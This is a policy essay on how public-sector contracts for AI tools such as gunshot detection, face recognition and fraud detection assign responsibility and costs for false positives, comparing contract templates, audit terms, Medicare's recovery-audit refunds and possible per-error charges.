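San José also has an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Questionnaire*, which lists false positives among the problems to watch for. It asks whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's accuracy and whether the city can see the study. But under an "entire agreement" clause like Sacramento's, the vendor's answers would have no contractual force unless the city attached the completed form to the contract.

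**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act classifies many police and welfare uses of AI as high-risk. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template for buying such systems, though the Commission describes them as a working document and not its official position. Under the clauses, the vendor must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds the parties have set in advance, and in the agency's own environment if the agency asks.

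The audit terms are stronger than any in the US contracts described so far. The agency may audit the vendor once a year and after any substantial change to the system, and may publish the conclusions. The audit report sets a deadline for fixing defects. A vendor that misses the deadline is in default, which in many legal systems lets the buyer end the contract or claim damages. The agency pays for the auditor and the vendor's reasonable costs, but it owes the vendor nothing if the audit shows that the vendor failed to meet its obligations.

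For false positives, all of this depends on the required accuracy level, which the template does not specify. The vendor promises "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the annex for the details contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."

A police force buying the software from the British laboratory test could write in the annex that the system must return a false match in no more than 2 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, and must find at least 970 of every 1,000 people who are. The software met both limits at a threshold of 0.85. The yearly audit, the deadline and the default would then all apply to false positives. If the force left the annex vague, an auditor would have no standard to measure the system against.

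The EU indemnity is narrow, with the vendor covering claims over intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights". A wrongly flagged person's claim might qualify if they argued that the police had processed inaccurate personal data, which EU law restricts, but an ordinary claim for wrongful arrest probably would not. The agency indemnifies the vendor for privacy claims that arise from the agency's own data. If police supplied an outdated watchlist that led to a wrongful stop, they could have to pay the vendor's costs as well as their own.

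Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, has criticized the template in several posts. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he writes that the accuracy article is "but an empty shell". He argues that agencies with little expertise will either copy a technical standard into the annexes or accept what the vendor proposes, while the few agencies able to fill in the annexes properly would not need the template. The second point seems too harsh, because an agency that can choose a good accuracy figure may still lack the lawyers to draft an audit procedure, which the template supplies.

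There is also a good reason to leave the number blank, since the right limit depends on how rare the target is and what happens to the people flagged. A rate that suits a search of mugshots could be far too high for cameras scanning a railway station. Sanchez-Graells proposes a library of developed options for each annex, which would help a small agency more than a blank annex or a single number for every use.

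The engineers' association IEEE has published a standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119-2025, that covers defining the problem, soliciting bids, evaluating vendors and monitoring the contract. Kim and Kesari recommend that state purchasing officials adapt it into model clauses, which they think would take up to a year. The standard is mainly a guide to the steps of a purchase, so officials would have to add error limits and penalties when they write the clauses.

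| | Does it name false positives? | Remedy for errors | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Criminal Justice | No, only "system errors" | Vendor liability, an indemnity and a right to terminate | Left to the contract |
| GovAI Coalition | San José's questionnaire does | Vendor must fix incidents | Left to the agency |
| EU model clauses | No, only "accuracy" | Vendor must correct defects by a deadline or be in default | Blank annex |
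| IEEE 3119-2025 | Describes purchasing steps, not contract terms | Left to the agency | Left to the agency |

### What agencies have signed

Kim and Kesari's study for the Federation of American Scientists gives the most detailed count of what state AI contracts contain. They classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah:

| Kind of provision | Share | Approximate number |
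|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, including indemnities | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 110 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 90 |
| Everything else | 12.3% | 460 |

These are shares of provisions, so they do not directly show how many contracts have each kind. But about 90 fairness and accountability provisions can appear in at most 90 contracts, so at least 125 of the 215 contracts, or 58%, had none.

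The study is less informative about who pays for errors because it counts indemnities as boilerplate. New Haven's contract with SoundThinking has an indemnity that applies without proof of fault, and Flock's standard terms have one that excludes misread plates. Both would fall in the 77%. The classification makes sense for a study of AI-specific terms, but a contract could consist entirely of boilerplate and still make the vendor pay for a wrongful arrest.

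Fergusson's 2023 collection for the Electronic Privacy Information Center is larger, with 621 contracts, but less detailed. Researchers searched contracting databases in all 50 states and requested records in 27 of them. Fergusson lists 47 agencies that received requests, and 21 of them, including Michigan's unemployment agency, provided no relevant documents. The collection is therefore broad but not a random sample.

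It also represents far fewer than 621 negotiations. Most of the contracts came through cooperative purchasing, so the same agreements appear under multiple states. For example, Alabama's and Alaska's lists both include a chatbot from the company Aisera at an estimated cost of $2,372,080. If the lead state did not ask for a limit on errors, the same omission appears under every state that joined.

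Kim and Kesari calculate that the contracts in this collection last seven years on average and have a median value of about $1 million. A typical contract might therefore cost around $143,000 a year. If the contract capped the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, a common limit, the vendor could owe no more than that amount. An agency that signed such a contract in 2026 without a term on false positives might have no good opportunity to add one until 2033.

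Audit rights in signed contracts do not always help the government find false positives. Michigan's contract for MiDAS, the unemployment-fraud system, let the state inspect the vendor's data privacy and security program at the state's expense. An inspector could have approved the program without reviewing any fraud findings. Michigan's replacement contract requires Deloitte to deposit its source code with an outside agent, who can check it at the state's request. Fergusson regards this as progress, but it would not necessarily have exposed the problem with MiDAS, because that software followed the rules the agency had approved. Checking a sample of closed cases by hand would have been more likely to reveal it.

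#### Looking for a limit with a price

No published government contract appears to set a maximum rate of false positives and make the vendor pay for exceeding it, so there is no record of how such a term works in practice. New York and Sacramento can receive service credits under their gunshot detection contracts, but false alarms do not count toward them. SoundThinking has described a guarantee that includes false positives, but neither city's contract contains it.

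In its terms with the City of Everett, Washington, the software company Govstream represents that its AI feature is suitable for the city's intended use. SoundThinking disclaims that kind of promise in Sacramento. The Everett terms define an "AI incident" as an alleged harm or near-harm involving the feature, and they list false information as an example. If the city asks, Govstream must investigate, report what it finds, and immediately stop using a feature.

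In a face recognition contract, a clause like this would probably cover a wrong match. It would also be easier to invoke than a service credit, since one alleged near-miss is enough and nobody has to calculate a rate. But the vendor would spend staff time on an investigation instead of paying a fixed sum for each error, and the person wrongly flagged would receive nothing from the investigation.

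### Why better terms are rare

The best evidence on how agencies bargain comes from the interviews in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Nari Johnson and colleagues spoke with 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024, and read some of the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates. They found participants through personal contacts, which skewed the sample toward large cities. They did not interview vendors, so the accounts of vendors' behavior come only from the cities.

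**Many purchases involve no negotiation.** The researchers concluded that cities most often acquire AI outside formal bidding, through small purchases, free tools and contracts that another government negotiated. Vendors also add AI features to products a city already has under contract, and several employees had struggled to switch those features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

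Model clauses don't help with purchases like these. Three of the seven cities had therefore created a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template for other agencies, requires a review of every new technology purchase that involves AI. A review can stop a bad purchase, but it doesn't let the city rewrite a contract that another government has already negotiated.

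Very low prices can have a similar effect. In August 2025, the General Services Administration arranged for federal agencies to use AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic for $1. Edwards (2025) argued in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the deals put the government in an "unbalanced position" because agencies could come to depend on the companies.

**Buyers often do not know what to ask for.** One employee recalled getting a vendor's performance figures and wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Vendors had calculated their figures on their own data, so a city could not easily compare two products. In one city, the team buying a chatbot never discussed the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Vendors often reported basic facts about their systems only when a city asked.

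An earlier study, *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), found much the same problem in state and federal agencies. The researchers interviewed 11 officials, then held workshops with 25 more. They reported that purchasing processes rarely take performance into account and that there is no common legal standard for how much error is tolerable. Google Cloud funded the work. Most interviewees already knew the technology well, so agencies without such staff may be in a worse position.

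Employees in Johnson's study said many vendors would not supply basic information or change their terms, often claiming that the information was their intellectual property. Three employees asked without success for accuracy figures broken down by measures such as demographic group, which would show, for instance, whether a face recognition system returns more false matches for Black women. One city received no performance evaluations for its gunshot detection system and no advice on how to do them, so its staff had to develop their own measures.

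When a vendor refuses to share information, the outcome depends on who in the city can block the purchase. Rebecca (a pseudonym), an IT director, worked in a city whose policy required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary, she canceled the purchase. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

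Sole-source purchases weaken the buyer further, because the vendor knows that nobody else is bidding. The buyer may still be able to bargain, as New Haven's terms with SoundThinking show. Some agencies may therefore have worse contracts than they could have negotiated, because they signed the vendor's form. The interviews suggest that both this and outright refusal by vendors are common, but they cannot show which matters more.

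#### The vendors' side

Vendors have understandable reasons to refuse open-ended liability. A single judgment can exceed what a contract earns, and the agency controls many of the causes, including the match threshold, the quality of the photographs and the conduct of its officers.

Some vendors go further and ask the customer to indemnify them. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025), written for lawyers who license AI tools, warns that suppliers may refuse an indemnity for data protection claims and request one for claims associated with the customer's inputs. In a face search, the input is the photograph that the police upload, so a vendor with that indemnity might try to charge the police for a lawsuit over a match to a blurry image. The guidance mentions a compromise in which the contract does not assign responsibility, but that usually leaves the loss with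 whoever suffered it first.

Guidance in the National Law Review recommends that customers seek an indemnity for inaccurate outputs and, if the vendor refuses, negotiate for other protections, such as error-detection tools or a requirement that a person review the output. Human review may catch some false positives, but it also gives the vendor someone to blame for the rest, and in a police department that person is usually an officer. The same guidance suggests capping liability at a multiple of the fees, with the multiple depending partly on how foreseeable the harm is, and harm is easy to foresee when a product sends armed officers to a location.

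The vendors' arguments justify a cap on what they pay and an exception for the agency's mistakes. They are much weaker as reasons for a vendor to pay nothing when its own reviewer was careless or when it released an update without testing it.

#### What could improve the agency's position

Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts, with renewal conditional on test results. This would let agencies bargain more often, although each round takes staff time that small cities lack. They also point out that a few large companies sell many products to governments, so a term that a company accepts for one product may be easier to obtain for its next.

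Fergusson proposes that legislatures or regulators make protective terms compulsory. Purchasing officers are harder to talk out of an audit clause when they can point to a law requiring it, as Rebecca could point to her city's policy. A compulsory clause would also apply to cooperative contracts. Utah has led many of these, so a better indemnity in its contracts could spread as widely as the current boilerplate has.

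Strict demands can also drive vendors away. *Contract clauses*, advice from the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, warns that unrealistic expectations about accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. The first state to insist on a limit for false positives might therefore receive fewer bids. That state would also have more trouble than later ones judging whether the limit was realistic, because it would have no earlier contract to compare it with.

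## Whether charging vendors for false alarms would work as oversight

When New York City's audit of ShotSpotter came out in June 2024, Comptroller Brad Lander told Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, that a renewed contract should penalize the vendor for too many false positives. He said the city could, for example, cut the fee if more than half of all alerts did not relate to a confirmed shooting. The audit called for better performance standards, among other changes, but did not propose a fee cut.

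Lander's idea amounts to oversight by price. The city would charge for errors and leave the vendor to work out how to make fewer, without having to inspect the software. The argument for doing this rests on six claims:

1. Charges change which alerts a vendor sends.
2. Somebody can count the errors.
3. The vendor controls the errors.
4. The agency will collect the money.
5. Vendors will accept the terms at a price that small cities can afford.
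6. The people wrongly flagged will be better off.

### How a charge changes the vendor's decision

Suppose a reviewer at a gunshot detection company hears a bang and thinks the chance that it was gunfire is r. The contract charges the company p for each false alert and q for each shooting it misses. Sending an alert costs the company (1 − r) × p on average, and staying silent costs r × q. An alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

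r > p ÷ (p + q)

The computer scientist Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general form of this rule for software that sorts cases into two groups. The charges determine how sure the company should be before it sends an alert:

| Charge for a false alert (p) | Charge for a miss (q) | Alert when the chance of gunfire exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $900 | 0% |
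| $100 | $100 | 50% |
| $100 | $900 | 10% |
| $300 | $900 | 25% |

If the company isn't charged for false alerts, it does best by alerting on any sound that could conceivably be a gunshot. New York's formula adds a slight further incentive, because a false alert raises the company's score.

A threshold of 10% can still be sensible. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraud would cost so much more. A city that considers a missed shooting nine times as bad as a wasted patrol should want the 10% threshold in the third row. Fewer than 90% of its alerts would be false, since many sounds would be far above the threshold.

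The fourth row adds a cost that neither the city nor the vendor pays. Say a false alert wastes $100 of officers' time, and one false alert in 5,000 leads to an injury or wrongful arrest that costs somebody $1 million. The average harm to the people flagged is then $200 per false alert, and the full cost is $300. If the city charges only for its own $100, the company will keep sending alerts for sounds that are between 10% and 25% likely to be gunfire, even though those alerts do more harm than good on average.

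Multiplying both charges by ten would not change the threshold, but the size of the charges still affects whether the company invests in preventing false alerts. Suppose a better sound filter costs $50,000 a year and would prevent 400 false alerts a year. The company would not buy it if the charge were $100 per false alert, because it would save only $40,000, but would buy it at $300, because it would save $120,000.

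The main danger of charging for false alerts is that the company will miss more shootings. A charge for misses is supposed to prevent this, but the police learn of only some misses. If they hear about one in four, a $900 charge costs the company an average of $225 per miss. With a $300 charge for each false alert, the company would then save money by staying silent unless a sound was at least 57% likely to be gunfire. To lower that threshold to the intended 25%, the city would have to charge $3,600 for each miss it discovers.

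### Medicare's charge for wrong findings

Outside AI, one federal program already takes money back from contractors for false positives. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, hires companies to search paid claims for overpayments. If a company is wrong, a hospital or doctor may have to return money that Medicare properly owed. CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025) for these companies includes several terms that the AI contracts described earlier lack:

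- The company earns a percentage of the money recovered, but it must return its fee if the hospital or doctor wins at any level of appeal.
- It cannot bill for a finding until the first two levels of appeal are over, or the time to use them has passed.
- A separate contractor audits its accuracy every month. CMS expects at least 95%, and each point above that adds 0.2 percentage points to the company's fee.
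- Software can make a coverage or coding decision alone only if the error is certain and, with rare exceptions, a written policy covers it.

CMS tightened the refund rule after a pilot. Eli's Hospice Insider's *Audits* explains that companies in the pilot returned the fee if they lost the first appeal but kept it if they lost a later one. In AAPC's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says*, a CMS official predicted that the new rule would encourage companies to stick to "clear-cut, black and white issues".

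The later results are consistent with that prediction. According to RevCycleIntelligence, the companies' accuracy averaged 96.4% in fiscal 2013, and appeals overturned 9.3% of their findings. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed, but checking a bill against written rules is easier than judging whether somebody meant to cheat. The program shows that a government can run such a scheme, but without a matching group of companies that kept their fees, it doesn't show how many errors the refunds prevented.

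Making a company refund its fee for a wrong finding also deters errors less than charging it a penalty. Suppose a company earns 15% of a $1,000 overpayment and spends $30 reviewing the claim. If it only loses the fee when it is wrong, the review is worth doing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 20%. If it also had to pay a $150 penalty for each wrong finding, the chance would have to exceed 60%. This helps explain a criticism that the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* describes, that percentage fees encourage companies to deny claims aggressively.

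The bonuses are small too. Perfect accuracy would raise a 15% fee to 16%, while reviewing a claim within six months of payment adds 1.5 percentage points.

### Who counts the errors

Medicare can charge for errors because each finding leads to a decision that somebody can appeal. Even there, the error counts differ. The outside auditors' figure implies that under 4% of findings were wrong, but appeals overturned more than twice that share. Appeals may use new evidence, so both figures could be right.

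Misread license plates are easier to count than false gunshot alerts, because anyone can compare the camera's photograph with the text of the alert. People can usually appeal fraud findings, which helps identify the false ones. False gunshot alerts are the hardest to count, since officers find nothing after most alerts. CBS News' *ShotSpotter technology sends NYPD after false alarms 87% of the time* counted every such alert in New York as false. A contract that did the same would charge the vendor for real shootings that left no evidence.

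Whether an alert is confirmed also depends on how hard the police look for evidence. Tom Chittum, a SoundThinking executive, told Smart Cities Dive that officers recover more evidence when they return in daylight after a night shooting. If unconfirmed alerts reduced the fee, a department could save money by not going back. A department that liked the product could instead accept weak evidence as confirmation.

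Durham, North Carolina, offers a useful comparison, because an evaluation of its one-year pilot counted 911 calls as well as sensor alerts. Philip Cook, an economist at Duke University, led the work. The figures below are approximate because they come from his published percentages:

| How police heard about the gunfire | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
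| 911 call only | 405 | 113 | 28% |
| Both | 217 | 96 | 44% |

Even when a resident and the sensors both reported gunfire, police confirmed fewer than half of the incidents, so many unconfirmed alerts must have been real. But police confirmed sensor-only alerts a third as often as incidents reported only through 911. False alarms could explain the gap, but so could drive-by shootings, which are common in the area and, Cook suggests, leave little evidence to find.

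Durham evidently did not treat a 911 call as confirmation, while New York does. The same system could therefore pass a contract test in one city and fail it in the other.

An outside checker could reduce these problems by investigating a random sample of alerts using one definition of a false alarm. If the sample had 100 alerts and half were false, the estimated false-alarm rate would normally be within ten percentage points of the true rate. That is precise enough to set a fee but not to judge any single alert. The checker would also still have to classify sounds that left no trace.

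### Lander's fee cut applied to New York

New York's police never confirmed more than 20% of alerts in any month the auditors examined, so the fee cut in Lander's example would have applied in all of those months. A cut that applies every month amounts to a discount, which the vendor can offset by raising its price.

The cut would not have rewarded improvement either. If the company had reduced the unconfirmed share from 87% to 60%, it would have paid the same penalty. To avoid the penalty in June 2023, it would have had to withhold 696 of its 940 alerts, but none of the 122 that police confirmed.

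A system that made no errors might also have failed. By the earlier estimate based on 911 calls, 360 to 450 of the June alerts were real. Police confirmed 122, so even without the false alarms, 66% to 73% of alerts would have been unconfirmed. The easiest alerts to confirm would be those that duplicate a 911 call, which add the least to what the police already know.

Lander was only giving an example in an interview, and a sliding charge would avoid some of these problems. The city could take June's 818 unproductive alerts as a baseline, then cut the monthly fee by $100 for each alert above it and add $100 for each one below. The company would earn an extra $11,800 if it got the number down to 700 and lose $8,200 if it let the number rise to 900. The baseline would have to move with the amount of gunfire, perhaps by following 911 calls, or the company would lose money in a violent month through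 no fault of its own.

A narrower option is to charge only for alerts that police show to be wrong. There were 47 in June 2023, so at $300 each the charge would be $14,100, or roughly 2% of the month's fee. The company would have little reason to complain, but it would pay nothing for false alarms that officers could not explain.

### Whether the vendor controls the error

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed that courts ask which side is better able both to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result.

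Police can often catch a misread plate more easily than the vendor can, because an officer can check the characters in seconds. The vendor is usually better able to catch a false gunshot alert, because its reviewer has the recording, while officers arrive after the sound has ended.

Many false positives have no single cheapest avoider. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident liability, that the idea assumes either side could prevent the accident alone. When care by both sides helps, making one side bear the whole loss removes the other's reason to be careful.

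In a hypothetical city, wrong license plate alerts cause $100,000 of harm a year. The vendor can halve the harm by spending $10,000 to improve its cameras. The police can spend another $10,000 of officers' time checking every plate before a stop, which prevents 60% of whatever harm would otherwise occur.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
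| Vendor only | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Police only | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

If the vendor pays for all the harm, the police have no financial reason to check plates, and the total cost is $60,000. If the city pays for all of it, as under Sacramento's assumption-of-risk clause, the police check plates but the vendor keeps its old cameras, and the total cost is $50,000.

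Shavell describes a rule, strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence, that gives both sides a reason to take care. The vendor would pay for the harm unless the police had skipped their check. The police would check, because skipping it would leave the city with a $50,000 loss. The vendor would buy the better cameras, because spending $10,000 would save it $20,000. A contract could copy this rule by making the vendor pay for injuries after a wrong alert only if the officers had followed the agreed procedure. But the police have this incentive only if the city actually pays when they skip the check, and many people who are wrongly stopped never sue.

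The agency also controls where it uses the system, and the share of alerts that are wrong depends on who walks past the camera, as the two British police forces' results showed. A penalty based on that share would therefore punish the vendor for the agency's choice of location. A charge based on false alerts per million faces scanned would better match what the vendor controls.

That charge would have another advantage over a rule that makes the vendor pay only when it was careless. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that people who can escape liability by taking proper care will do too much of a risky activity, because they do not pay for the accidents that still happen. Under such a rule, a careful vendor could sell unlimited scanning at a flat price without paying for the false alerts. If it paid for each one, it would have a reason to charge police by the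 scan, which would give them a reason to scan fewer people.

### Whether the agency will collect

Britain has tried performance penalties in benefit assessments, with discouraging results. In 2011–12, the Department for Work and Pensions paid Atos Healthcare £112.4 million to have medical staff, not AI, assess people who claimed sickness and disability benefits. The contract set 32 service levels, and the department could claim service credits when Atos missed them.

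The National Audit Office's *Contract management of medical services* (2012) found that the department had applied only about 10% of the credits triggered. The department had suspended the scheme twice, after Atos argued that it had misjudged the number of cases and changed the requirements. The department relied on one national supplier and generally did not check the performance data Atos sent.

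The quality target was also too easy. It allowed 5% of reports to be unsatisfactory, and Atos met it in all but two months. About 4% of reports, or roughly 20,000 people's assessments in 2010–11, fell below professional standards. The auditors recommended a stricter target.

For later contracts, the National Audit Office's *Contracted-out health and disability assessments* (2016) reported that providers had met only 13% of their targets for report quality in a period beginning in September 2014. It described a cycle of optimistic targets, underperformance and costly recovery. This time the department did collect, deducting £86 million between 2014 and 2018, according to Big Issue, which cited a parliamentary committee, but the companies still missed key targets. The deductions were around 4% of annual costs, based on an estimated £1.6 billion for 2015 to 2018.

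Police departments may have even less interest in collecting, because they may see some benefit in a false alarm. In the New York City Comptroller's press release on the audit, the police department argued that officers who respond to an alert deter crime simply by being there. A missed shooting can also leave a wounded victim without help and a police chief facing questions, while the time lost to false alarms is spread over many short visits.

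Automatic deductions would help. In Medicare, CMS uses a database to prepare each company's invoice from claims that meet the conditions for payment, and it subtracts fees for overturned findings from the next invoice, so nobody at CMS has to start a dispute. A city could do something similar by having its finance office, instead of the police, apply the charges.

### What vendors would charge for the risk

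A vendor that expects to pay $100,000 a year in charges will probably add about that much to its price. On average, this costs the city nothing, because the city gets the money back as credits. The vendor still has a reason to improve, because it keeps the difference if it makes fewer errors than it expected.

Vendors may also want to charge more to cover uncertainty about the number of false alerts, which is proportionally larger in small cities. If each alert has a 20% chance of being false, a city with 100 alerts a year will have about 20 false ones, typically give or take 4, which is 20% of the expected number. With 10,000 alerts, the typical variation is only 2%. But a vendor with many customers can average out this variation across them. ShotSpotter operates in more than 160 cities, so the uncertainty in a small city is a weak reason to charge a much higher price there.

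The cost of checking alerts is a better objection to charging vendors for false alarms. An outside review that costs $50,000 a year adds $5 to each alert in a city with 10,000 alerts a year, and $500 in a city with 100. Small cities would have to share a reviewer, perhaps through the state or the cooperative purchasing programs many already use. Sharing would also give them more bargaining power, since a vendor can refuse one town more easily than a group of fifty.

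A vendor will reasonably ask for a limit on its total charges, but a low limit removes its incentive to avoid false alerts once it reaches that limit. If the charge is $300 and the annual limit is $30,000, the vendor pays for the first 100 false alerts and nothing for the rest. From then on, its best threshold is zero again. The city would need to set the limit above what the vendor would owe in an ordinary bad year.

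### Who gets the money

A fee reduction goes to the city, so a person whom police stopped because of a false alert benefits only if the charge leads to fewer false alerts.

The city could profit from false alerts. If it receives $300 for one that cost it $100 in officers' time, it makes $200, and the police have less reason to tell the vendor about causes such as a noisy construction site or an outdated watchlist.

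The vendor's incentives are the same whoever receives the charge. Shavell notes that both sides behave well if the injurer pays the state and the victims bear their own losses, since victims who expect full compensation may become careless. That reasoning hardly applies here, because a woman whose face resembles a suspect's can do nothing to prevent a false match, so paying her would not make her less careful.

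The city could therefore split the $300. It would keep $100 for the officers' time, and $200 would go toward compensating the people harmed.

### Alternatives to a charge in the contract

Several other measures would put some of the cost of errors on vendors or help the people wrongly flagged:

| Measure | Would it change which alerts the vendor sends? | Would it pay the person wrongly flagged? | What it depends on |
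|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund paid by vendors | Yes, if vendors pay for each false alert | Yes | A count of errors and a rule on who qualifies |
| Required insurance | Only through the premium | Only after a successful claim | Policies that cover AI errors |
| Published error counts | Slightly, through the vendor's reputation | No | Police who record outcomes |
| Renewal conditional on tests | Yes, if the agency is willing to leave | No | Tests the vendor cannot prepare for |
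| Right to sue the vendor | Yes, if enough people sue | Those who win | A law that creates the right, and affordable lawyers |

If vendors paid $200 per false alert into a compensation fund, a city with 500 false alerts a year would collect $100,000 annually. If one false alert in 5,000 causes a $1 million loss, the city would need $1 million about once every ten years. That loss could come in the first year, so a state fund that pooled many cities would be safer. A flat levy on vendors could raise the same amount, but it would not give them a reason to make fewer errors.

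The fund would also have to decide who was wrongly flagged. Paying everyone whose charges prosecutors dropped after a face match would compensate some guilty people, but requiring proof of innocence would exclude people like those in Michigan whose employers never supplied the records that could have settled their cases. If only vendors paid into the fund, police would have less reason to check alerts, so cities should contribute when officers skip a required step.

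Requiring vendors to carry insurance would make sure that money is available when a small vendor could not pay a large judgment. It would not make the vendor liable. Insurers could charge higher premiums to vendors with more errors, but they would need error data that few agencies collect, and some insurers now exclude AI from their policies.

Publishing error counts is the cheapest measure, and New York's auditors recommended it. The police department replied that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it. The CBS headline suggests that this worry is fair, but withholding the figures is a poor response. A city could publish the numbers of confirmed, unfounded and unconfirmed alerts separately, alongside the same figures for 911 calls, so readers could make the comparison that Durham's evaluation allowed.

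An agency could make renewal depend on a test like the one described earlier, with real guns and firecrackers. The testers would know what made each sound, which avoids the problem of unconfirmed alerts. Losing the contract would also cost the vendor much more than any of the service credits above. But the vendor's reviewers might be stricter if they knew a test was under way, so the testers would have to spread the sounds over several months without warning them.

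An agency also has to be willing to act on the results. Durham's council voted not to continue after the pilot, although the evaluation was inconclusive about whether the system had reduced gun violence. Houston announced in 2024 that it wanted to leave its contract early, after local reporters found that only 5% of alerts had led to an arrest. An arrest rate is a worse measure of false alarms than a test, since police often fail to catch the person who fired a real shot.

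A state could let people sue a vendor for a minimum sum if its false alert led to a stop or an arrest. If one in 100 wrongly flagged people sued and won $10,000, the vendor would pay an average of $100 per wrongly flagged person. That equals a $100 contract charge per person, but no police department would have to agree to collect it.

Lawsuits are an expensive way to transfer money, because both sides pay lawyers, and few people would sue over a five-minute stop. But courts award more for worse injuries, so the vendor would pay most for the alerts that did the most damage. A flat charge would cost the vendor the same whether officers drove past an empty lot or held a family at gunpoint.
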